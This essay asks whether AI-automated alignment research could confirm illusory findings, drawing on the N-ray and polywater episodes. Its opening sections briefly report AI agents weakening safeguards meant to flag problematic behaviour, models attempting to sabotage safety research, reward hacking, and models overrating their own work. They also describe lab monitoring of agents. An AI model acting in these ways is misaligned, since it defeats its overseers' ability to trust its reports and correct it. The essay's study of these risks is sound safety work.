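# Could AI-assisted alignment research confirm its own mistakes? Lessons from illusory findings in science

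## Automated alignment research and how research can confirm an error

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and to find out whether they do. It concerns a system's aims, not its skill or its morals. *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, a Transformer article on automating safety research, gives two examples. An aligned system may be too weak to do what its user wants, and a system that faithfully helps a scammer run a phishing attack is aligned with the scammer. The field is small. By the article's estimate, about 100 people worked full time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT language model in 2018, and about six times as many by 2025.

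AI now does part of alignment research. A research agent is an AI model set up to carry out research steps on its own, such as writing code and running experiments. Alignment research is automated when these agents propose ideas, run experiments or judge results with little human help. The leading AI companies want more of it, and some researchers plan to hand alignment research to successive generations of AI, each of which would help align the next. But human scientists working carefully and in good faith have several times confirmed effects that did not exist. Automated research could go wrong in the same way, and in alignment a false result might lead a company to believe that a dangerous system is safe.

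### Why alignment researchers measure proxies

Researchers cannot directly observe what an AI system is aiming at. For example, a model is honest if it says what it believes, but researchers have no agreed way to read its beliefs and compare them with its statements. Instead, they might ask the model a thousand questions with known answers, press it to answer some of them falsely, and count how often it still gives the true answer. The score is a proxy, meaning something measurable that stands in for a property nobody can measure directly.

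A model's score on an honesty test may not reflect how honest it is. A model that learned a popular misconception from its training data will get a question about it wrong even when it answers honestly. A model that recognises the test may answer truthfully there and lie elsewhere. Developers who train a model on questions much like those in the test may teach it the answers without changing its honesty. In this last kind of failure, which researchers call metric gaming or reward hacking, the score rises but the quality it was supposed to measure does not.

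In many other fields, mistakes eventually become visible, as when a bridge sags because an engineer miscalculated its load. But a faulty honesty test may go unnoticed for a long time, because a model that passes it still looks honest in ordinary use. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, told Transformer that good behaviour from chatbots in limited roles is very little evidence about more capable systems that work more independently. The researchers the magazine interviewed knew of no public benchmark (a standard set of scored tasks) for deciding whether a model is aligned enough to do safety research by itself.

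### What AI agents do in the laboratories at the end of 2026

OpenAI sorts its research into six phases, using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running the training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that agents took on more work of every kind between January and August. Writing code was the largest category at the start of the year. Technical help and the monitoring of training runs (the long computations that produce a model) then grew markedly, while high-level planning remained a minimal share of the agents' output. People still set the priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern", a system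 that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarizes newer figures from a November report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human intervention an estimated 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied widely by kind of work, with 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

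OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they hand to agents, so better delegation could account for some of the rise over time. In the September analysis, an AI classifier decided whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This second limit matters more for alignment research, where work often has no clear outcome and so drops out of the count. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the OpenAI researchers interviewed criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop", though they also said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped to generate key insights for training the GPT-6.2 Astra model.

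In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic, which makes Claude, graded its research tasks by how much of each the AI performs. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy), according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. It worked at least as a collaborator on more than 90%, and ran none of the measured work fully autonomously. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records for the analysis. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried them out, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades.

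Google DeepMind, like OpenAI and Anthropic, claims that its frontier models have already contributed to their own development, according to Transformer.

The percentages from OpenAI and Anthropic measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the two companies. Both sets broadly show agents doing much of the building and running while people make most of the decisions. They reveal much less about alignment research in particular. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) noted in March that existing data may not show whether automation speeds up AI capabilities more than safety. The closest evidence from OpenAI is that contributions to safety and alignment, counted in workweeks, grew 77% from January to September. The company linked the growth to new hires, staff who moved into safety work, and the aftermath of a July security incident involving the AI company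 Hugging Face. This count shows where researchers put their effort, but not how much of the work agents did.

It is clearer which alignment tasks agents can do than how much of the work they do. Transformer reported that current models, given a description and some supervision, can write the code for an alignment experiment, run it and plot the results. Companies also use models to interpret other models' inner workings and to monitor the reasoning that models write before they answer. Anthropic has built agents that audit new models by designing tests and probing for bad behaviour, and in 2026 it built automated alignment researchers.

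### Ways of checking a result

When research produces results faster, there are more to check. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists in many disciplines. The scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for verification of AI output. The methods of checking are much older than AI, and most have an equivalent in everyday life.

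In a blind test, the person recording the result does not know which result to expect. A wine taster who scores wines from bottles hidden in paper bags cannot favour the expensive label, even unconsciously. A negative control is a test run where the effect cannot be present, so a positive result means the method is faulty. For example, someone who doubts a brand of pregnancy test can dip one in tap water. If it reads positive, earlier positives from that brand are weak evidence of pregnancy.

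A held-out test uses data that whoever developed the method has never seen. Teachers similarly keep exam questions out of the practice sheets, so that pupils can't do well just by memorising the practice answers. But a test that measures a proxy still measures only that proxy when the data is new, just as a pupil can pass a spelling test on unseen words without being able to write a letter.

Independent replication means that other people repeat the study with their own materials and instruments. AI has become very good at a weaker check, which is rerunning a paper's own code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark on which AI systems try to reproduce published results this way. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly exhausted the benchmark fifteen months later. A rerun can expose a typing error in a table, or code that does not produce the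 published numbers, but it cannot expose a measure that was wrong from the start, because it uses the same measure.

All these checks are less reliable when the people or machines behind them share a weakness. A correlated error is a mistake that several studies, people or models make because of a shared cause, as when five drivers follow the same navigation app into a closed road. Suppose each of three reviewers misses a certain kind of flaw one time in ten. If their lapses are independent, all three miss it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If they always miss it together, because they learned from the same textbook or are copies of the same model, the probability stays at one in ten, and three approvals are no better evidence than one. Anthropic's automation index may have the same problem on a small scale, since one Claude model gathered the evidence and another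 graded it.

It is therefore valuable to have an outside check that does not share the assumptions, instruments or interests of the people who made the finding. Such checks can be hard to arrange at a company with secrets. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's progress. It measured the company's improvement on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, as The Rundown AI summarised the finding, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. METR has no stake in a flattering answer, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so other researchers cannot check the reasoning themselves.

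### Fraud, caught errors and confirmed errors

Research can mislead because someone intends it to, as when a scientist fabricates data or an AI agent with an aim of its own sabotages a study. An article in Transformer describes a prominent 2006 paper on Alzheimer's disease that contained clear evidence of fraud and yet helped to guide the field for nearly 20 years. The article overstates the paper's importance, since the amyloid hypothesis it supported dates from the early 1990s and also rests on genetic evidence. Still, years of citations did not expose the fabrication. The article also mentions AI models that researchers caught trying to sabotage safety research, and EconoTimes reported that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

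Monitoring is the natural defence against sabotage, and the laboratories do a lot of it. According to IT之家, one system at Anthropic checks agents' actions before they take effect, and in August 2026 it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion actions. Another reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which the 50 or so most urgent go to a person. Systems like these check for dangerous or forbidden actions, and an agent that runs a badly conceived experiment exactly as instructed has done nothing forbidden for them to block.

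Most mistakes involve no ill will, and many come to light quickly. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. According to The Rundown AI, the company revised fourteen of the manuscripts the next day and withdrew three others after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. The subject made the error easier to catch quickly, because a mathematical proof lays out every step and competent readers will agree that a sign is wrong, whatever they hoped to find.

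Other honest errors survive, and further work makes them look stronger. A researcher expects an effect and sees it in an ambiguous measurement. Colleagues adopt the flawed method and see the effect too. Those who see nothing may blame their own technique and keep quiet. Published results that agree then accumulate, and researchers begin each new study with more confidence than the last. This produces an illusory finding, which is a reported effect that other researchers confirm although it does not exist or is not what they took it to be. Checking for fraud will not expose the error, because no one has lied.

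A model's error is honest, in the sense used here, if no hidden aim lies behind it. Much of what goes wrong with current models qualifies. Transformer cites a study in which language models rated their own actions as safer and more correct than they were. Herd saw this as delusion, though others might suspect deceit. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, pointed to a source of error that looks less innocent. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some behaviours and penalising others, discourages it from pointing out problems in its own work, because admitting a problem lowers its reward. A model trained this way need not have a hidden aim, but its reports will still lean towards success, much like those of a scientist who badly wants a paper accepted.

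The subject here is honest errors, made by people or machines, that further research confirms. Sabotage by AI systems is a serious danger with its own literature, but preventing it would not reduce these errors. Human scientists have confirmed such errors before and have sometimes corrected them. Which checks exposed the illusory findings, and does AI assistance weaken those checks?

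## N-rays: an effect seen only by observers who expected it

In March 1903 René Blondlot, a professor of physics in the French city of Nancy, announced a new kind of radiation, which he soon named N-rays after the city. Within three years, about a hundred other researchers had written nearly 300 articles on it, according to *René Blondlot et les rayons N* (Bloch, 1986). The rays did not exist, but Bloch rules out trickery, so this was an honest error.

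Blondlot was a respected physicist who had measured the speed of radio waves and twice won a prize from the Academy of Sciences in Paris for his experiments. Physicists also had reason to expect new radiation, since Wilhelm Röntgen had discovered X-rays in 1895 and Henri Becquerel radioactivity a year later. In *Os “raios N” de René Blondlot*, the historian Roberto de Andrade Martins argues that Blondlot's first papers on N-rays were careful and orthodox by the standards of the time.

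### How the detector worked

Blondlot's work on N-rays began when he was testing whether X-rays are polarised, meaning that their vibrations favour one direction. His detector was a tiny electric spark between two metal points, which he expected to brighten when X-rays struck it. In one test he put a quartz prism in front of the X-ray tube and moved the spark to one side, out of the direct beam, but it still seemed to brighten. Nobody had managed to bend X-rays with a prism, so he concluded that the tube was also giving off something else.

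Blondlot checked this result sensibly. When he reversed the prism or replaced it with a flat plate of quartz, the spark no longer brightened. But he knew each time what he had put in the beam, and he judged the brightness by eye.

In a typical later experiment, the experimenter shut a lamp inside a metal case with a small aluminium window, which blocked ordinary light but, according to Blondlot, let N-rays through. He set a lens or prism in front of the window and darkened the room. Where he expected the rays to fall, he placed a weak spark, a small gas flame or a card painted with calcium sulphide, which glows faintly after exposure to light. An observer judged by eye, without a measuring instrument, whether the glow grew brighter. Someone might then slide lead or wet paper, which were thought to stop N-rays, into the path, and the observer would judge the same way whether the glow dimmed.

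### Why careful observers saw the rays

In December 1903, the German physicist Otto Lummer suggested that eye movements could explain the apparent brightening. Rods, the cells that work best in faint light, fill the outer part of the retina, while nearer the centre they are mixed with less sensitive cones. A small movement of the eye can therefore make a dim object seem brighter although its light has not changed. Stargazers use the same effect when they look slightly to the side of a faint star. Blondlot's instructions encouraged this effect, since, as Bloch recounts, he told observers to see the source without looking at it, or they would see nothing.

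The glow seemed to vary all the time. An observer who knew that a colleague had just removed the lead expected the glow to brighten, and soon saw it brighten. Some of the brightening was real but had another cause. S. G. Brown in England noticed that a phosphorescent screen glowed more strongly near his body. He at first suspected rays, but then found that his body heat was warming the screen.

Blondlot's measurements also agreed closely with one another. In January 1904 he reported that an aluminium prism split the rays into eight beams, and he calculated a refractive index for each, a measure of how strongly a material bends a beam. He measured the indices again with a lens at three distances from the lamp. For one beam the prism gave 1.68 and the lens gave 1.67, 1.66 and 1.67. He also got similar wavelengths from three different gratings. John Burke of the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge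 had seen no effect himself, but the wavelengths persuaded him that Blondlot had probably observed something objective.

The agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, because the same person judged the brightness each time and knew the earlier results. The Canadian physicist C. Schenck showed that the prism measurements could not have been made as Blondlot described. Rays passing through a slit 5 millimetres wide, 14 centimetres from the lamp, would have spread over about 2 degrees, but Blondlot claimed to separate two beams only 1.5 degrees apart. According to Martins, Blondlot never replied to Schenck.

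Meanwhile, Augustin Charpentier, a medical physicist in Nancy whom Blondlot had invited to watch his experiments, reported N-rays from nerves and muscles and said he could trace the outline of a living heart. Jean Becquerel, Henri's son, reported that chloroform reduced the emission from metals. Blondlot announced a second type, N1 rays, which dimmed a screen instead of brightening it. After that, an observer could take either brightening or dimming as a sign of radiation.

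In the first half of 1904 the Academy's journal listed 53 papers on N-rays and five on radioactivity. Judging by the names Martins lists, roughly three-fifths of the 53 came from Nancy. Counts of the whole literature vary. The Spectator's *Science and Accuracy* (1907) gives 176 original papers between 1903 and 1906, while Martins's monthly figures, which run to January 1906, add up to 122 papers in favour and 49 against. How many scientists said they had seen the rays is less certain than how many papers appeared, but the biographical entry *Blondlot, René-Prosper* gives fourteen or more besides Blondlot.

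### The photographs

N-rays left no mark on a photographic plate, but a plate could record the spark they supposedly brightened. Blondlot described such an experiment in February 1904. He exposed one half of a plate to the spark while lead and wet paper shielded the spark from N-rays, and the other half without the shield. To even out the spark's flickering, the operator moved the plate back and forth every five seconds until each half had been exposed ten times. In 39 of 40 trials, the half exposed without the shield showed the stronger image.

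Expectation can bias even photographic evidence if a person has to move the plate. The American physicist Robert Wood, who later watched Blondlot's team expose a plate, suspected that the operator unconsciously held it a little longer on the N-ray side. An extra half second each time would have given that side 10% more light. Wood's other explanation was that the spark's brightness varied, by an estimated 25%. But random variation would not favour the same side in 39 of 40 trials, so the timing explanation is more plausible.

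The mathematician and physicist Henri Poincaré thought that neither could produce differences as clear as those on the plates. Burke, who got two equal images when he tried the experiment, suspected that the metal shield was disturbing the spark electrically. Blondlot had already guarded against this in some trials by comparing paper soaked in pure water, which he said stopped the rays, with paper soaked in salt water, which he said let them through. After Burke's criticism he also put an earthed metal casing around the spark, and the difference remained. Lummer and his colleague Heinrich Rubens also failed to reproduce the photographs, and the dispute became about whose plates to trust.

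Wood proposed a test to settle whether N-rays were real. It would use two screens that looked the same, one with wet paper sealed between sheets of aluminium and the other with dry paper. One person would choose the screen for each photographic plate and record the choice, and another, who did not know the choice, would expose a dozen or more plates. If N-rays were real, the plates would match the record.

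### Failures abroad and the appeal to trained eyes

Researchers outside France had reported failures from the start. In September 1903, after Rubens gave a talk in Berlin, he and three other German physicists said they had tried the experiments without success. Rubens had written to Blondlot for advice and received a courteous description of the apparatus. Some people outside France did report success, including one in Ireland and several doctors who wrote to *The Lancet*.

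Blondlot did not mention the German failures in the papers that followed, but in November 1903 he wrote that people differ greatly in their ability to see small changes in brightness, and that some need practice. In March 1904 he said that only three or four of the many people he had shown the effects to could not see them. Some of his supporters went further and claimed that only the Latin races had sensitive enough eyes, because fog had dulled the eyesight of the British and beer had dulled that of the Germans.

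The appeal to skill had some basis, since a beginner at a microscope often misses what a trained biologist sees at once. But it let N-ray researchers dismiss any failure to see the effect by treating it as proof of poor eyesight or technique. It even persuaded people who had seen nothing. When Poincaré visited Nancy, he saw no effect, but he had not expected to, because he could not manage the unfocused gaze that Blondlot recommended.

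Enrico Salvioni, a physicist at Messina in Italy, at first believed in N-rays. After months of failure he switched to thin glowing lines, as Blondlot advised, and began to see changes in brightness as he moved them. But the more finely he measured, the more bright positions he found, until there were 50 or 60 within 20 centimetres, so an observer could find one almost anywhere a theory required. In July 1904 Salvioni reported a negative control in which he turned off the lamp, took away the lens or blocked the path with lead. He still found brighter and dimmer positions, so what his trained eye was detecting did not depend on the rays.

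### Wood's visit to Nancy

Wood, an optics expert at Johns Hopkins University, went to Nancy in September 1904 at Rubens's urging. His account appeared in *Nature* on September 29, and Hines reprints it in full in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*. Wood admitted he had arrived doubtful. He watched experiments for about three hours and saw none of the changes his hosts described.

When the physicist Robert Wood could not see the changes in brightness that N-rays were said to cause, the experimenters blamed his eyes. Wood then tested them by asking them to watch the spark's light on a screen and say when he put his hand in the path of the rays. They never got it right. They reported the screen turning bright and dark while his hand was still, and when he did move it, the changes they reported bore no relation to its movements.

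The next demonstration used an aluminium prism to spread the rays into a spectrum. The observers moved a thin line of phosphorescent paint across it and noted where the line brightened, claiming to locate those places to within a tenth of a millimetre. Wood removed the prism in the dark, and the positions they found did not seem to change. He then asked them to tell from the screen which way round he had set the prism. They were wrong in all three trials and blamed fatigue. Someone guessing would get all three wrong one time in eight, so the trials could not prove that the observers were guessing. But the errors were hard to reconcile with an effect that trained observers supposedly saw without difficulty.

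In the last experiment, the observer held a steel file in front of his eyes because its N-rays were said to make a dimly lit clock face easier to see. Wood secretly replaced the file with a piece of wood of the same size and shape. The observer still saw the clock more clearly.

In an ordinary demonstration, the observer knew when the rays were meant to be present, so a real effect and his expectation could explain a report of brightening equally well. Wood's tests distinguished between these explanations. In the test with a piece of wood, the observer wrongly believed that a source of N-rays was in front of him, and he reported the effect he expected. In the test with the hand, he could not know whether the rays were blocked, and his reports did not match when they were. Lack of training could not explain either result, because this observer had supposedly learned to see N-rays.

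### Doubts about Wood's account

In *The Theatre of the Blind* (1993), the sociologist Malcolm Ashmore criticised later writers for accepting Wood's story so readily. Martins similarly objects that Wood was almost convinced before he arrived that N-rays did not exist, and that readers have only his word for what happened. Wood might have exaggerated the failures, left out experiments that worked or even made things up.

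Later writers added to the story. Wood described removing the prism in one sentence and did not say what he asked anyone to do afterwards. In the American Physical Society's *September 1904*, Wood asks Blondlot to repeat his observations. In Bloch's version, Wood slips the prism into his pocket, and in Tes' *Historic Blunders* it is the assistant who still sees the rays. These retellings all depend on Wood's testimony, so they do not corroborate it.

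Ashmore's criticism is fair with regard to Wood's reputation, but it does little to strengthen the case for N-rays. Salvioni had found much the same fault in his own laboratory before Wood went to Nancy. Blondlot could also have answered Wood with a blind test, and he soon had the opportunity.

Henri Piéron, a 23-year-old psychologist who helped edit the French journal *Revue Scientifique*, had tried the experiments without success and had been printing critical notes since June. The journal proposed to seal pieces of lead and bars of tempered steel in boxes that looked alike. Blondlot or his assistants would say which boxes held the steel, which they believed gave off N-rays. The Spectator reported that Blondlot refused because he thought the phenomena "far too delicate" for such a trial. That reason was hard to reconcile with a refractive index given to two decimal places, or with his claim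 that nearly everyone could see the effects.

### How the belief collapsed

Support for N-rays began to decline before Wood's visit, although he usually gets the credit for ending the affair. In the first half of 1904, an average of 13 papers a month favoured N-rays. The number fell from ten in July to one in August. French scientists always published less in the summer, but Martins calculates that the holidays would explain a drop of only about 40%. He attributes the rest to Salvioni's results, Piéron's campaign, new work on how the eye sees faint light and the growing strangeness of the claims.

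Seven more favourable papers came out in November, after Wood's letter, but almost none followed. According to Hines, the historian Mary Jo Nye (1980), in *N-Rays*, found only one later confirmation presented to the Academy. Blondlot retired in 1909 and kept believing in the rays until he died in 1930.

Failed replications raised doubts about N-rays, though the published record understated how many there were. Late in 1904, when the *Revue Scientifique* asked French scientists for their opinions, Pierre Curie, Jean Perrin and others disclosed that they had tried the experiments and seen nothing. Piéron later described a contagion of doubt, in which sceptics grew bolder once they knew that others shared their view. But supporters could blame the failures on the observers, so the failures alone could not refute the claim. Salvioni's control and Wood's substitutions avoided this objection by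 testing people who did see the effect.

Expert witnesses had not exposed the error. Eleuthère Mascart, the president of the Academy and an authority on optics, had gone to Nancy with Louis Cailletet and Jean Becquerel. Blondlot said that the three repeated the measurements themselves and left without any doubt, and that Mascart took home a photograph he had helped make. They were distinguished and probably careful, but they used Blondlot's apparatus and knew what they were supposed to see. When the *Revue Scientifique* asked Mascart about N-rays at the end of the year, he replied that he had no opinion.

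## Polywater: laboratories that repeated the same contamination

Polywater was a supposed new form of water that Soviet chemists first reported in 1962 and gave up in 1973. It was thick and dense, evaporated slowly and stayed liquid far below water's freezing point. Unlike N-rays, these properties did not depend on the observer's expectations, so a sceptic who measured the liquid without knowing what it was would have found them too. The chemists were wrong about what the liquid contained, and laboratories in several countries repeated the mistake when they repeated the experiment.

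### A second liquid in the tube

Nikolai Fedyakin, who worked at a technological institute in Kostroma, northeast of Moscow, studied how liquids behave in very fine tubes called capillaries. According to The Skeptic's *Nothing but a Dirty Film?*, his were about 0.003 millimetres wide. Over about a month, a new column of liquid about 1.5 millimetres long formed in some of the sealed tubes, separate from the original liquid and denser than it. Fedyakin thought that vapour had condensed as a film on the glass, and that the film had thickened into a "daughter" column that kept some of the film's unusual character.

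Boris Deryagin, who ran a surface forces laboratory in Moscow, took up the work and soon dominated it. His group left open capillaries of freshly drawn quartz or glass in water vapour just below saturation, the point at which vapour normally begins to condense. In later experiments they also pumped out most of the air. After some time, a few of the tubes contained liquid.

Bolander and Kassner (1969), in *Cluster Structure Of The Anomalous Liquid Water*, listed the properties Deryagin had reported. The liquid was 20 to 30% denser than water and fifteen times as viscous, and it expanded one and a half times as much when heated. Its vapour pressure, a measure of how readily it evaporates, was low and did not depend on the width of the tube. This suggested that the low pressure came from a change in the liquid itself rather than from the pull of the nearby glass.

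Deryagin's group had also obtained odd liquids from acetone, methanol and acetic acid. *Polywater* (Manning, Adams and colleagues, 1972), a report from a Canadian government laboratory, pointed out that acetone molecules do not form hydrogen bonds with one another. Every later theory of polywater relied on these links between neighbouring molecules. The acetone experiment was therefore an accidental negative control. It gave a positive result where a polymer like polywater could not form, but Deryagin's group did not analyse the liquids for impurities.

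### Why copying the experiment confirmed it

Few Western scientists noticed the work until Deryagin spoke at a conference in Nottingham in 1966, and even there only one British scientist, Brian Pethica, showed much interest, according to Distillations' *The Rise and Fall of Polywater* (2020). Pethica directed a Unilever research laboratory. His group followed Deryagin's directions and reported in *Nature* in 1969 that it had obtained a gel-like liquid that expanded more than water. The group suspected that silicates, compounds of silicon and oxygen, had leached out of the glass. But Deryagin had also used quartz tubes, from which leaching seemed unlikely, so the group left the question open.

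Chemists could not easily analyse the liquid because they had so little of it. In October 1970, Time's *Doubts about Polywater* put the combined stock of all the world's laboratories at less than a vodka glass. Many groups had only micrograms (millionths of a gram). Manning and colleagues later estimated that polywater contained about 0.1% solid material, or a billionth of a gram in a one-microgram sample. Few instruments of the time could detect so little silicon, let alone measure it. Researchers could measure the liquid's freezing point, viscosity and expansion under a microscope, and they compared those measurements.

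Such measurements could not distinguish a new form of water from contaminated water. Anything dissolved in water slows its evaporation and lowers its freezing point, which is why salt melts ice on roads. W. W. Mansfield, an Australian chemist, observed in 1971 that most of polywater's physical properties were typical of ordinary salt solutions.

The procedure may even have selected for contaminated tubes. Water vapour below saturation does not readily condense on a clean surface, but a speck of salt can absorb water from the vapour, which is why table salt clumps in a damp kitchen. In the Canadian experiments, at most 15% of the capillaries in any run contained liquid, and researchers studied those and ignored the empty ones.

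Repeating Deryagin's procedure could show that it reliably produced a thick liquid, but not whether the liquid was polywater. Suppose a laboratory that followed his directions had an 80% chance of obtaining the liquid if polywater existed, and the same chance if impurities caused the effect. Even ten successes would then leave the odds between the two explanations unchanged. This is a correlated error, because the laboratories all copied the same procedure. To tell the explanations apart, someone has to run a test for which they predict different results.

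### A spectrum that matched nothing known

Spectroscopy seemed to offer such a route. A spectrometer records which frequencies of light a sample absorbs or scatters, and because chemical bonds vibrate at characteristic frequencies, the pattern can identify a substance. Ellis Lippincott of the University of Maryland was an expert in the technique and had one of the best instruments in the country. On June 27, 1969, he and three colleagues published the spectra of the liquid in *Science* and named it polywater. One of the colleagues, Robert Stromberg of the US National Bureau of Standards, recalled in Slate (2013) that they had compared polywater's infrared spectrum with those of roughly 100,000 substances and found no match.

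Lippincott's group had looked for contamination. According to Physics Today's *Spectra Suggest Anomalous Water is a Stable Polymer of H2O*, the spectra showed no sign of silica gel, oils or greases, and two kinds of chemical analysis found no impurities. A third test found no significant silicon and only traces of sodium. The group concluded that the liquid was water whose molecules had joined into a polymer, a large molecule built from many repeated units.

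But the lack of a match could mean either that the liquid was a new compound or that it was a mixture nobody had put in the collection. The group also calculated a density of 1.39 grams per cubic centimetre, which fell within the range Deryagin had reported. It based this figure on how strongly the liquid bent light, assuming that polywater and ordinary water bend light equally for the same number of molecules. Because the calculation already assumed that the liquid was water, the agreement with Deryagin's range was poor evidence that it was.

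In ordinary water, each hydrogen atom sits close to one oxygen atom and is only weakly attracted to the oxygen in a neighbouring molecule. Lippincott's group proposed that in polywater the hydrogen sat midway between two oxygens and bound both tightly. It estimated the bond's strength at 60 to 100 kilocalories per mole, compared with about 4 for an ordinary hydrogen bond, and the distance between the oxygens at 0.23 nanometres instead of 0.28. The atoms could then form flat sheets of hexagons or highly branched chains.

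Some chemists were unconvinced from the start. Two groups trying to make polywater told Physics Today that Lippincott's team had never used a capillary for more than one sample, which suggested to them that the glass was releasing something into the water. Lippincott replied that using each tube once had been convenient, and that he saw no reason a tube could not be reused. Reusing the tubes would have been an easy way to test the objection.

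The *Science* paper led to many more publications on polywater. Ackermann (2006), in *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature*, counted 20 in 1968, 55 in 1969, 132 in 1970 and 129 in 1971, with a total of 445 from 1962 to 1974. These figures include both critical and supportive publications, and by late 1971 most new papers were critical.

The chemist Felix Franks, who published a history of the affair in 1981, also dated the rapid growth from the American paper. A review quoted on the physics blog Condensed Concepts (2012) lists the causes he gave, including scientists who rushed out incomplete work to be first, weak reviewing at journals that printed short notes on fashionable subjects, exaggerated press reports, and officials at defence-funded agencies who did not want the Soviet Union to lead in another field. According to The Christian Science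 Monitor's *Polywater*, he thought the scientists were deceived but not, at least at first, foolish. Kirkus Reviews (1981) criticised him for blaming the press too much and the scientists' own dreams of glory too little. Haste and ambition help to explain why so many people joined in, but not why they found the liquid, since Pethica's group had spent three years on its cautious paper and found it too.

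### Theories of a substance that did not exist

Theorists soon calculated whether the proposed structure could hold together. Leland Allen and Peter Kollman reported in *Science* in 1970 that it could and that it fitted polywater's physical properties. They used CNDO/2, an approximate method that estimates the energy of an arrangement of atoms supplied by the user. Arrangements with lower energy are more stable.

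The calculated stability of Lippincott's six-sided ring depended heavily on what it was compared with. Using the same method, Manning and colleagues found the ring more stable, by 157 kilocalories, than six separate water molecules with the same stretched bonds, but less stable, by about 70 kilocalories, than six ordinary water molecules arranged as in a form of ice. They warned that the second comparison was misleading too, because the method was adjusted to favour water's normal bond lengths and angles. Another group tried three methods that were more rigorous and got conflicting results. The most sophisticated method predicted that the ring would be unstable.

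Even a correct calculation could have shown only that such a polymer was possible, not that the liquid in the capillaries was that polymer. Theorists also took the disputed measurements as given, so a model that fit the spectrum or the density was not independent evidence for polywater. They had many structures to choose from, including chains, stars and tetrahedral clusters. *Structure of "polywater"* (1969) proposed clusters with water molecules at the corners of twelve-sided solids, and recommended them as "less unattractive" than several earlier models.

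Older theory counted against polywater. Deryagin believed that it was the most stable form of water. If so, ordinary water should turn into it on contact, and the oceans should have changed long ago. A supporter could answer that only a quartz or glass surface can start the change. The chemist Joel Hildebrand replied that water had been in contact with silica, the material of quartz and most sand, for millions of years, so it was hard to see why any ordinary water was left. Anyone could have made this argument in 1962 without doing an experiment. The physicist Frank Donahoe started from the same premise but warned in *Nature* that polywater might be the most dangerous material on earth.

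Allen and Kollman withdrew their model in 1971 because better calculations had shown that the symmetrical bond had a much higher energy than the normal one. They also cited a new measurement of polywater's molecular weight that did not fit their structure, and Lippincott's failure to reproduce his own Raman spectra.

### Finding out what was in the liquid

In March 1970, Denis Rousseau and Sergio Porto of Bell Laboratories reported in *Science* that polywater made in quartz capillaries was heavily contaminated, with sodium contents of 20 to 60%. They also found that a strong band in the Raman spectrum, which others had attributed to polywater, came from the quartz tube. One sample burned and turned dark brown when Rousseau aimed a laser at it, which is hard to explain if it contained only hydrogen and oxygen.

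Later that year about 300 people attended a symposium at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania, where Deryagin gave the opening talk. When someone asked about the impurities that other laboratories had found, he said he could not be responsible for bad results that were not his. But if impurities explained the American results, the Americans had not replicated his discovery. Lippincott told the meeting that impurities were a problem in his laboratory too and that he had struggled to repeat his findings. Stromberg said the new evidence cast serious doubt on the polymer.

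According to Time, an analysis found that Deryagin's own samples were also badly contaminated. They contained organic compounds, including lipids and phospholipids, which are ingredients of human sweat. Robert Davis, a chemist at Purdue University who worked with Rousseau, said that an invisible cloud of material from the skin and lungs surrounds every person, and that glass may absorb it. Even a very careful chemist could therefore contaminate a capillary.

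Rousseau tested the idea by wringing the sweat from his T-shirt after a game of handball and measuring its infrared spectrum, which closely resembled that of polywater. *Science* published the comparison in January 1971. The collection of 100,000 substances had provided no such match. The resemblance removed the main reason for thinking that only a new substance could produce the pattern, though it did not prove that every sample contained sweat.

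Rousseau also reported a test with heavy water, in which deuterium, a form of hydrogen with about twice the mass, replaces ordinary hydrogen. Heavier atoms vibrate more slowly, so if the infrared absorption came from the hydrogen in the water, it should have moved to a lower frequency by a predictable amount. Rousseau did not see this shift and concluded that the infrared bands did not come from water molecules. This was a better test than another successful preparation of polywater because a polymer of water had to produce the shift and an impurity did not. The test also didn't require identifying the impurity.

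Manning and colleagues first prepared the liquid in capillaries and saw the reported behaviour, including droplets that appeared within the liquid as it cooled. They then collected enough to analyse by passing water vapour through porous glass, whose tiny holes gave it a very large surface area. One sample left a solid residue of 0.08% by weight when it dried. The solids they tested contained silicon and sodium, and the infrared spectrum closely resembled that of a silica sol (a suspension of fine silica particles) they had made deliberately. They concluded that polywater was a silica sol. This conclusion is less certain for samples from other laboratories, because the porous glass was 96% silica and so an obvious source of the silica they found.

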